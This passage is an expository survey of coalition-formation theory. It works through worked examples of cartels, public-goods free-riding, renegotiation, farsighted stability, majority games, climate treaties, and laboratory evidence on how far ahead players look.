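| Coalition sizes | Profit per firm | What a group can gain by leaving | Binding agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | Nobody can leave | Yes |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2.88 in the pair, 5.76 alone | A member of the pair ends with 4 | No |
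| 2, 2, 1 | 4.50 in the pairs, 9 alone | Nothing, since a firm that leaves its pair ends with 4 | Yes |
| 3, 1, 1 | 3 in the trio, 9 alone | A member of the trio ends with 4 | No |
| 3, 2 | 5.33 in the trio, 8 in the pair | A member of the trio ends with 9 | No |
| 4, 1 | 4 in the group of four, 16 alone | Two of the four leave together and end with 4.50 each | No |
| 5 | 7.20 | One firm ends with 9 | No |

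A firm that leaves the cartel earns 16 at first. The other four then earn 4 each, so they split into two pairs to earn 4.50 each. This lowers the profit of the firm that left to 9, still more than the 7.20 it earned in the cartel. Total profit falls from 36 under the cartel to 27.

Ray and Vohra worked out the cases up to nine firms. The outcome is inefficient with five to eight firms, but with nine there is again an efficient agreement. The cartel is stable when every structure at which departing firms might stop is itself unstable, and adding firms can create or remove a stable structure of this kind. They found a similar pattern for public goods, where efficient outcomes occur only for scattered numbers of players. Using a bargaining model, Ray and Vohra show in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods* (2001) that the inefficiency is bounded.

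### Free-riding on a public good

A three-player example from their survey shows the problem more simply. The players can pay for something they will all use, and a player who stays out still benefits from what the other two pay for.

| Structure | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {123} | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| {1, 23} | 16 | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| {2, 13} | 7 | 16 | 7 | 30 |
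| {12, 3} | 7 | 7 | 16 | 30 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

The payoffs resemble those in the three-firm market, except that the members of a pair now do better together than apart. If player 1 leaves the grand coalition, players 2 and 3 stay together because separating would reduce each one's payoff from 7 to 6, so player 1 gets 16. With only internal deviations, the grand coalition is not a binding agreement, and the coarsest binding agreements are the three structures with a pair.

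As in the three-firm market, dividing the 36 differently would not keep the grand coalition together. With side payments, all three players could gain by moving from {1, 23} back to the grand coalition, but once player 1 has left, he cannot rejoin under the rules.

Diamantoudi and Xue remove that restriction, so any group can deviate, and coalitions can merge as well as break up. A solution in their theory, called an extended equilibrium binding agreement, is a farsighted stable set of coalition structures.

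The grand coalition is now a solution by itself, for much the same reason as the three-firm cartel. From {1, 23}, player 2 leaves player 3, and all three then merge. The difference is that player 2 has to accept 6 instead of 7 temporarily.

However, {1, 23} is also a solution by itself:

- From {123}, player 1 leaves to get 16 instead of 12.
- From {1, 2, 3}, players 2 and 3 form a pair to get 7 instead of 6.
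- From {2, 13} or {12, 3}, player 1 leaves his partner, expecting to end with 16, and the other two then form a pair.

The last two routes depend on the optimism built into farsighted dominance, because players 2 and 3 could instead propose a merger of all three and get 12 each. By symmetry, {2, 13} and {12, 3} are solutions too. Foresight therefore makes full cooperation possible here, but the theory doesn't predict whether the players will cooperate or one of them will free-ride.

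### A condition that makes full cooperation stable

Diamantoudi and Xue prove that the grand coalition is a solution by itself if it is Pareto efficient and two further conditions hold:

- Everyone prefers the grand coalition to the structure in which all the players are alone.
- In every other structure, at least one player who has a partner would prefer the grand coalition.

To see why, start from any structure other than the grand coalition. If some players have partners, one of them prefers the grand coalition, so he leaves his coalition and is then alone. In the new structure, either everyone is alone or another player with a partner prefers the grand coalition and leaves too. Each departure adds a coalition, so eventually everyone is alone, and then they all agree to merge. Everyone who moved prefers the grand coalition to the structure he moved from.

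Markets like the one with five firms meet these conditions. All coalitions in a structure earn the same profit, so the firms in the largest coalition get the smallest shares. Each of these firms gets at most the average share, and the average is highest under the full cartel. The five-firm cartel is therefore a solution when coalitions can merge as well as break up, although it fails when they can only break up.

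When the conditions fail, every solution may be inefficient. Diamantoudi and Xue show that this can happen even if players can make side payments. Players may turn down a structure that they all prefer because they expect some of the others to deviate from it.

### When payoffs along the way count

The argument for the grand coalition leaves out what players get before the process ends. Ray and Vohra therefore return to the public-goods game with a model in which agreements last one period and players discount future payoffs by δ. When everyone is alone, the three players get the first chance to merge.

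Suppose player 1 leaves the grand coalition. He gets 16 for one period. One of the other two then leaves the pair, so everyone gets 6, and in the following period they all merge again. Compared with staying, player 1 gains 4 and then loses 6, so leaving makes him worse off if δ is greater than 2/3.

In this model, the free-riding structures are no longer stable. If player 2 leaves player 3, he gets 6 instead of 7 now and 12 instead of 7 in the next period. Even if player 1 then free-rides again, player 2 has lost 1 and gained 5, so he leaves whenever δ is greater than 1/5. If the players are patient enough, the process therefore ends only at the grand coalition.

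Now raise the lone player's payoff from 16 to 19 and leave the rest unchanged. The grand coalition still meets Diamantoudi and Xue's conditions, because they concern the players who have partners. But by leaving it, player 1 now gains 7 and loses 6 one period later. Since δ is less than 1, he leaves however patient he is. The process never stops:

| Period | Structure | Payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
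| 1 | All together | 12, 12, 12 | 36 |
| 2 | One player alone, two in a pair | 19, 7, 7 | 33 |
| 3 | All alone | 6, 6, 6 | 18 |

After the third period, all three merge and the cycle starts again. Each player is equally likely to be the one who leaves, so in the long run each averages (36 + 33 + 18)/9, or about 9.67, per period. Each would average 12 if all three could commit to staying together.

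### Agreements that need consent to change

The cycle depends on players being able to leave without permission. If an agreement remains in force until everyone whose membership would change consents, a player can't leave the grand coalition for 19, because the other two would refuse. The three players can still renegotiate the agreement together.

Renegotiation can also bring a free-rider back. In the version where the lone player gets 16, players 2 and 3 could end their partnership and then propose a merger of all three. If they would rather stay together, they could offer player 1 more than 16 to join them. Both results are efficient, but in the second player 1 keeps an advantage from having moved first.

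Renegotiation matters even without externalities. In another of Ray and Vohra's examples, a single player is worth nothing, any pair is worth 1, and all three together are worth slightly more, say 1.2. Suppose agreements are irreversible, a randomly chosen leader picks the coalition, and its members must share equally. The leader then forms a pair, because half of 1 is more than a third of 1.2, and the extra 0.2 is lost.

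Whether this happens depends on the sharing rule. Suppose the members, including the leader, split a fraction k of the total equally, and the leader also keeps the rest. He gets 1.2 × (1 − 2k/3) in the coalition of all three and 1 − k/2 in a pair. He includes everyone if k is at most 2/3, because he then keeps enough of the extra 0.2 to do at least as well as in a pair.

With renegotiation, the pair forms first and then admits the third player. The two partners' agreement stands until both agree to end it, so the newcomer can't play them off against each other, and they can admit him without risking what they already have. The players reach the efficient outcome, although they lose 0.2 in each period before he joins.

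Ray and Vohra report a result by Hyndman and Ray for games without externalities and with finitely many states. If changes need the consent of everyone affected and players don't randomise, the process ends at an efficient outcome. The result assumes that players prefer others to do better when their own payoffs stay the same. Without that assumption, players can remain at an inefficient outcome. For example, two pairs worth 1 each might never merge into a group worth 3, because whoever receives the offer demands the whole extra 1, so the proposer gains nothing.

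With externalities, renegotiation can fail even if the players are considerate in this way. Ray and Vohra call their example the failed partnership. A coalition of all three is not feasible, and the other structures pay as follows:

| Structure | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {1, 23} | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| {2, 13} | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| {12, 3} | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Suppose players 1 and 3 are partners, so the coalition structure is {2, 13}. All three players would be better off alone, in {1, 2, 3}, but player 1 refuses to release player 3 because he knows that players 2 and 3 would then form a pair and leave him with nothing. If they did so after one period, he would be giving up 5 in every period for a single payment of 6, which would leave him worse off if δ is greater than 1/6. The players therefore stay in {2, 13}.

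A credible promise by players 2 and 3 not to pair up would solve the problem, and so would a large enough payment to player 1. Players 2 and 3 would earn 20 between them in each period, so they could compensate him for the 5 he gives up.

But such payments can also create inefficiency. Gomes and Jehiel studied a game in which every pair is bad for its own members and worse for the player left out. Without payments between coalitions, everyone stays alone, which is efficient. With payments, two players may form a pair so that the third will pay them to dissolve it. After he pays, the same thing can happen again.

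Hyndman and Ray found a condition that guarantees eventual efficiency even with externalities, if players' strategies don't depend on past events. The condition is that, whatever the current structure, the grand coalition can give every player at least as much as he gets now. The public-goods game meets this condition if the players can divide the 36 as they like. The failed partnership doesn't, because its three players can't work together.

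### One merger at a time

Full cooperation is harder to reach if players can't all merge at once. In Funaki and Yamato's *Sequentially Stable Coalition Structures*, each step either merges two coalitions or splits one coalition in two. A structure is sequentially stable if farsighted players can reach it by such steps from every other structure.

In the public-goods game with equal sharing, the grand coalition fails this test because the last merger would require a lone player to accept a payoff of 12 instead of 16. The free-riding structures pass if a player can leave a coalition on his own. For example, players 2 and 3 can reach {1, 23} from {1, 2, 3} by merging.

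With four players, the last merger can join two pairs, so no player has to be alone just before it. This helps in a four-player game from Herings and colleagues, where each player gets 6 in the grand coalition and 3.5 when all are alone. Players 1 and 2 merge first, although this cuts their payoffs to 3. Players 3 and 4 now get 5.5 each, but they merge too and temporarily accept 5. The two pairs then merge, and everyone gets 6. If three players start together, each of them gets only 4, so they are willing to break up and follow the same sequence of mergers. The grand coalition is therefore sequentially stable, although nearsighted players would refuse the first merger.

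Funaki and Yamato show that the efficient grand coalition can also be sequentially stable when players share a common resource. Their *Stable Coalition Structures under Restricted Coalitional Changes* (2014) considers the case where negotiation costs are so high that only two coalitions can merge at a time. It gives sufficient conditions for the grand coalition to be stable and an algorithm for checking whether it is.

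### Agreements built on earlier agreements

In the models so far, a coalition that joins a larger one loses its separate identity. *Efficiency in face of externalities when binding hierarchical agreements are possible* (Heitzig, 2011) instead lets coalitions sign further agreements with each other while keeping their earlier ones. For instance, two groups of countries that have each linked their members' carbon markets could then link the two groups' markets to each other.

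Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, studies where this process leads when players discount future payoffs. Those who sign a new agreement share the surplus it creates, measured against what they were getting without it. Everyone receives a positive share. In the public-goods game with equal shares of the surplus, the payoffs from full cooperation therefore depend on when the players sign:

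| Situation when all three sign | Payoffs before | Surplus | Payoffs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is alone | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 12, 12, 12 |
| Players 2 and 3 have an agreement | 16, 7, 7 | 6 | 18, 9, 9 |

Under the earlier rule, player 1 would have to give up 16 for 12. Here he gets 18, so the agreement makes him better off too. But each player would now like the other two to form a pair before all three sign.

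Heitzig proves that, for every discount factor, an agreement that covers everyone lasts even if any member can cancel it. Cancelling the overall agreement puts the players back where they were before they signed, so anyone who would gain by cancelling it would not have signed. Cancelling an earlier agreement inside it also ends the overall one, because one of its signatories no longer exists. But the players who want that could have cancelled the earlier agreement before signing the overall one. A free-rider can't leave and count on the others to stay together, since his departure ends the agreement for them too.

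Whether the players ever sign such an agreement is a harder question. Heitzig proves that they do, with probability 1, in each of these cases:

- There are only three players.
- The players are impatient enough. Nobody then finds it worthwhile to cancel an agreement, so the players only merge, and n players need at most n − 1 steps.
- Every player prefers every version of full cooperation to every arrangement without it.

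The three-player result means that raising the lone player's payoff to 19 no longer produces an endless cycle. Under the one-period agreements, patience helped keep the grand coalition together when the lone player got 16. In Heitzig's model, patience can delay full cooperation, because patient players lose little by holding out for a better division.

With four or more players, the only alternative to full cooperation is to form and cancel smaller agreements forever. Each version of full cooperation starts from a particular situation and needs every player's signature. Players who are doing well in that situation may refuse to sign because they want better terms, and which players are doing well can change as they form and cancel agreements.

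Heitzig found a four-player example in which two pairs take turns forming and dissolving, but it relied on an earlier, weaker test of when a move is worthwhile. Under his current test, players can't follow such a cycle on a fixed schedule, because some player always reaches a situation they would rather not leave. Whether players can cycle at random is still unknown.

These results assume that players can make side payments of any size. Without such payments, full cooperation would still last once reached, but many of the guarantees that players reach it would fail.

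## When does foresight matter, and how far ahead do people look?

In the three-firm market, foresight makes no difference when a split needs unanimous agreement and only two coalitions can merge at a time. The cartel and the three separate firms are both stable, and any pair breaks up. But when any firm can leave and all three can merge at once, whether the cartel lasts depends on whether the firms look ahead.

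### When nearsighted and farsighted players agree

In games without externalities, the farsighted core equals the ordinary core if coalitions can only break up and any part of a coalition can leave and divide its earnings freely. To prove this, Ray and Vohra have to show that foresight gives nobody a new reason to stay or to leave.

Suppose players 1 and 2 leave a coalition because both expect to gain after all later moves. Since coalitions can only break up, the two end up either together or alone. Outsiders don't affect their payoffs in either case, so they could have got the same payoffs in a single move, by leaving as a pair or individually. A nearsighted player would have left too, so the original structure was not in the core.

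The result also holds when players receive payoffs in every period, as long as merging never lowers a coalition's total. A group that leaves then gets a series of payoffs, and it could have secured the weighted average of that series at once by staying together. If that average is better than what its members have now, they already have a nearsighted reason to leave. The argument doesn't apply to the three-firm cartel, because a firm that leaves earns 16 only while the other two stay together, so it can't secure the average of 16, 9 and 12 by itself.

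Dominance invariance is a more general condition that Mauleon, Molis, Vannetelbosch and Vergote introduced for matching problems in 2014. It requires ordinary and farsighted dominance to be the same relation. So whenever B farsightedly dominates A through a chain of moves, some group that prefers B to A must also be able to move directly from A to B.

With unanimous splits and pairwise merges, the three-firm market meets this condition. The structure {1, 2, 3} dominates every structure with a pair, and longer chains create no further dominance relations. If all three firms can merge at once, the condition fails. Firm 1 would veto a direct merger from {1, 23}, but the cartel farsightedly dominates that structure because firms 2 and 3 can separate first and then all three can merge.

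Under dominance invariance, nearsighted and farsighted players have the same undominated structures and the same stable sets. But a stable set may not exist, as in the three-player cycle. *Coalition Formation Under Dominance Invariance* (Kimya, 2022) therefore adds a second condition, which rules out endless chains of structures that each dominate the one before. Together, the two conditions guarantee exactly one farsighted stable set, which equals Chwe's largest consistent set.

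This agreement is surprising, because Chwe's test is pessimistic and farsighted dominance is optimistic. To see why it holds, suppose Chwe's set contained two structures A and B, with B dominating A. Some structure in the set must deter the move from A to B. B can't deter it, because everyone who moves prefers B to A, so the deterrent must be a structure C that dominates B. The same argument gives a structure D that dominates C, and so on forever, which the second condition rules out.

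Even when the stable sets agree, nearsighted and farsighted players may behave differently. Both of Kimya's conditions hold if any firm can leave the cartel, the remaining firms stay together, and only two coalitions can merge at a time. In that case, a nearsighted firm would still leave the cartel for a payoff of 16, but a farsighted one would not.

Dominance invariance is easy to satisfy if any group that can start a chain towards a state can also go there directly. But Kimya shows that among games where players can divide a coalition's earnings freely, only trivial ones satisfy it.

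In three kinds of matching problem (marriage markets, roommate problems, and job markets where couples look for two positions), a single matching forms a farsighted stable set if and only if it is stable for nearsighted players. Atay, Funck and colleagues (2023) prove this for couples in *Matching markets with farsighted couples* and credit the other two cases to earlier work. The reason is easiest to see in a marriage market. Suppose M is a stable matching and the players are currently in a different one. Every current pair that M would separate includes someone who prefers M, since otherwise the two would want to leave M for each other. That person leaves their partner, and once these pairs have broken up, the pairs in M can form.

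Foresight can still determine whether players reach the stable matching. In an example with three hospitals and two couples, nearsighted players can cycle forever among three unstable matchings without reaching the only stable one. In one of the unstable matchings, hospital 3 employs its third choice, whose partner works at hospital 1. If hospital 3 is farsighted, it lets her go. The couple won't accept having only the job at hospital 1, so they move to the stable matching, in which she works at hospital 2 and he works at hospital 3, which ranks him first.

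### Majority voting

Nearsighted and farsighted stability can also agree in games with strong externalities. *Hedonic Games with Externalities* (Abe, 2016) studies n players with one vote each, where k is the smallest number of votes that makes a majority. Each coalition votes as a block. If the coalitions come out in favour of a proposal one at a time, in random order, a coalition's power is the probability that its votes complete the majority. Its members share this power equally.

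With four players, k is 3. In {12, 3, 4}, the pair completes the majority in four of the six possible orders, so its power is 2/3, or 1/3 per member. The two single players get 1/6 each.

Abe proves that the farsighted stable set consists of exactly those structures that contain a coalition of k players. Each of these k players gets 1/k and everyone else gets 0. No structure in the set dominates another, because the outsiders can gain nothing until someone leaves the majority, and no other structure in the set would give the majority's members more than the 1/k they already get.

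Whether nearsighted players agree depends on what they expect outsiders to do. Abe (2017), in *Stable Coalition Structures in Symmetric Majority Games*, works through the case of seven players, where k is 4:

| Structure | Power per player | Stable if deviators expect outsiders to stay as they are? | Stable if deviators expect the worst? | In the farsighted stable set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1234567} | 1/7 | No | No | No |
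| {1234, 567} | 1/4 in the majority, 0 outside | No | Yes | Yes |
| {1234, 56, 7} | 1/4 in the majority, 0 outside | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| {123, 456, 7} | 1/9 in the trios, 1/3 alone | No | No | No |

In {1234, 567}, player 4 can leave the majority and hold the balance between two trios, which raises his power from 1/4 to 1/3. If he is nearsighted and expects the others to stay as they are, he leaves. But the trios' members would then have only 1/9 each, and four of them could form a majority without him. He therefore stays if he is farsighted, or if he is nearsighted but assumes the worst. Farsighted stability thus agrees with the cautious nearsighted test. With five or six players, the two nearsighted tests give the same answer.

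Von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set is the same for nearsighted and farsighted players when the number of players is odd, but with four players the nearsighted set also contains structures like {12, 3, 4}. A majority of three would need player 1 or player 2, who each already have 1/3 of the power and wouldn't gain by joining. Farsighted players 3 and 4 overcome this by first forming a pair, which raises their own power from 1/6 to 1/4 each and lowers that of players 1 and 2 from 1/3 to 1/4. Player 1 or player 2 will then join them.

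### Looking a fixed number of moves ahead

A firm needs to look only two moves ahead to see no gain in leaving the three-firm cartel, where its payoff is 12. If it looks one move ahead, it expects 16 and leaves. If it looks two moves ahead, it expects the other two firms to separate, which reduces its payoff to 9. If it looks three moves ahead, it expects the cartel to form again, which returns its payoff to 12.

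Looking further ahead doesn't always make a coalition safer. Take the earlier political game, in which members with more than half of the ruling coalition's power can expel the rest. Suppose four politicians with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 rule together.

- If they look one move ahead, some of them expel the others to get larger shares, and this continues until one is left.
- If they look two moves ahead, nobody is expelled. In any group of three, the strongest fears that the other two will expel him next, so he won't help to form it. In a group of two, the weaker member has the same fear.
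- If they look three or more moves ahead, three of them expel the fourth and then stop. They can now see that no two of the three will dare to expel the other, because the weaker of the two would be next.

A very long horizon can also give a different answer from unlimited foresight. Mauleon, Sempere-Monerris and Vannetelbosch (2023), in *Limited Farsightedness in R&D Network Formation*, study firms that form links to do research together. If all firms look the same fixed number of moves ahead, at least two, networks with two separate groups of nearly equal size are stable. Unlimited foresight instead predicts networks with one group containing three-quarters of the firms, which fail the stability test for limited foresight.

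### A climate treaty with a finite horizon

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) uses a finite horizon in its model of climate treaties. There is one treaty, and countries that haven't signed it act alone. Countries join or leave one at a time, and those with more to gain are more likely to move next.

Each sequence of moves has a value for each country that takes part. To calculate it, we add the increase in the signatories' total payoff when a country joins and subtract the decrease when it leaves. A country that is "farsighted till horizon τ" accepts a sequence only if the sequence's value after τ moves is at least what the country would get as the sole signatory. A nearsighted country has a horizon of 1.

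In one example, pollution harms countries 1, 2 and 3 but not country 4. Suppose country 4 signs first, country 1 joins, and country 4 then leaves. Country 4 gets 4.5 as the sole signatory. The signatories' total is 16.313 while both countries are in the treaty and 11.569 after country 4 leaves, a fall of 4.744. The sequence is therefore worth 4.5 to country 4 after two moves but −0.244 after three, so country 4 refuses to sign if it looks three moves ahead.

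There are 36 possible sequences, and country 4 signs first in 30 of them. Applying the test at each horizon gives these results:

| Horizon | Sequences that every participating country accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 36 |
| 3 | 30 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 5 or more | 6 |

Yet all 36 sequences end with a treaty between two of the three vulnerable countries. A longer horizon changes only how likely each pair is to sign. For example, the chance that countries 1 and 2 sign rises from about 44% to 46%.

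This kind of foresight differs from farsighted dominance, in which a player compares his current payoff with his final one. Country 4 ends up with 4.5 whichever pair signs, the same payoff it gets as the sole signatory. It refuses only because the value of the sequence includes the losses its departure causes the treaty.

A cost of leaving has a much larger effect. Country 4 gets 3.076 when all four countries are in the treaty and 4.5 if it leaves, so a cost of at least 1.424 keeps it in. No other country would gain as much by leaving, so this cost makes the four-country treaty stable. The total payoff under that treaty is 27.8, compared with 25.1 when only a pair signs. But the countries reach it only if country 4 signs first, which has a probability of 19%. Otherwise they still stop at a pair. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries should choose the sequences that lead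 to the full treaty, because the three vulnerable countries earn more there and country 4 loses nothing.

### When only some players look ahead

If some players are farsighted and others are not, the outcome depends on who has to make a temporary sacrifice or give up an immediate gain. In Xue's example, player 1 has to accept a payoff of 0 before player 2 can make a move that gives them both 10. Player 2 gains immediately from that move, so only player 1 needs foresight.

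In the four-player game where each player gets 3.5 alone and 6 when all four cooperate, a single nearsighted player can block full cooperation if only two coalitions can merge at a time. The players have to form two pairs first, and each player's payoff falls when he joins a pair.

One nearsighted firm is also enough to upset the three-firm cartel when all three can merge at once. Suppose firm 1 is nearsighted and leaves to earn 16. One of the other two firms then ends their partnership, all three merge again, and firm 1 leaves again. If each structure lasts one period, firm 1 averages about 12.3 per period, slightly more than the 12 it would earn in a lasting cartel. The two farsighted firms average only about 9.7 each. They could refuse to take firm 1 back, but if all three then stayed separate, they would earn only 9 each.

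### What people do in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments on foresight have mostly used networks, in which players add and cut links. The usual test of stability for nearsighted players is pairwise stability, which requires that no player gains by cutting a link and no two players would both agree to add one.

Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2016), in *Limited farsightedness in network formation*, found evidence against assuming that people are either nearsighted or fully farsighted. Networks that were stable under either assumption failed to emerge if people who looked only a little way ahead would have changed them. When several networks were pairwise stable, the outcome depended on how much foresight players needed for each one to last, not on its efficiency.

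In *Myopic or Farsighted?*, the same four researchers had earlier reported that their results supported farsighted stability and strongly rejected nearsighted behaviour. In their later conclusion, they still reject pure nearsightedness but no longer support full foresight.

Nearsighted predictions did better in an experiment reported in *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games* (Teteryatnikova and Tremewan, 2020). Participants received a stream of payoffs while the network was changing, so a temporary loss cost them money. Nearsighted tests precisely identified the most stable networks, but only farsighted tests predicted some of the other networks that lasted. The most successful farsighted tests assumed that players are pessimistic about where a deviation will lead, which is closer to Chwe's approach than to the farsighted stable set.

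In *Dynamics and stability of social and economic networks* (2021), Carrillo and Gaduh had groups of six people form links that both sides had to accept. Most choices were the best ones for a nearsighted player, though some participants were more sophisticated than others. According to the working-paper version, groups tended to settle on a pairwise stable network if there was one and didn't settle if there wasn't. When there were several, groups tended to choose one with high payoffs. This seems to conflict with Kirchsteiger and colleagues' finding that efficiency didn't matter, but both findings could be right if the high-payoff networks also needed little foresight.

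Trying to look ahead can also cause mistakes. In Comola and Fafchamps (2015), *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Link Formation with Competition*, players reached a stable configuration in 86% of games. Their mistakes came mostly from overthinking and from reluctance to link with people who had been disloyal earlier in the game. A player who refuses such a partner is responding to past moves, which a theory based only on the current structure leaves out.

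These findings don't directly show how many moves ahead people would look when forming coalitions. If we represent a coalition as a group whose members are all linked to one another, three separate players need three new links to become one coalition, and a player who leaves a group of three has to cut two. One move between coalition structures can therefore take several moves in a network, and someone who looks only two links ahead may not foresee the result of a single merger.

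On the other hand, players have fewer possibilities to consider when they form coalitions than when they form networks. Morbitzer, Buskens and colleagues (2014), in *How Farsightedness Affects Network Formation*, count 34 network shapes for five people, ignoring who is in which position. Five people can form only seven types of coalition structure, so looking ahead may be easier.

The game with four politicians would be a good way to measure foresight in coalitions directly. If people look one move ahead, the expulsions should continue until one player is left. If they look two moves ahead, nobody should be expelled, and if they look further, exactly one player should be expelled. The three-firm market can't separate the last two cases, because firms stay in the cartel whether they look two moves ahead or are fully farsighted.
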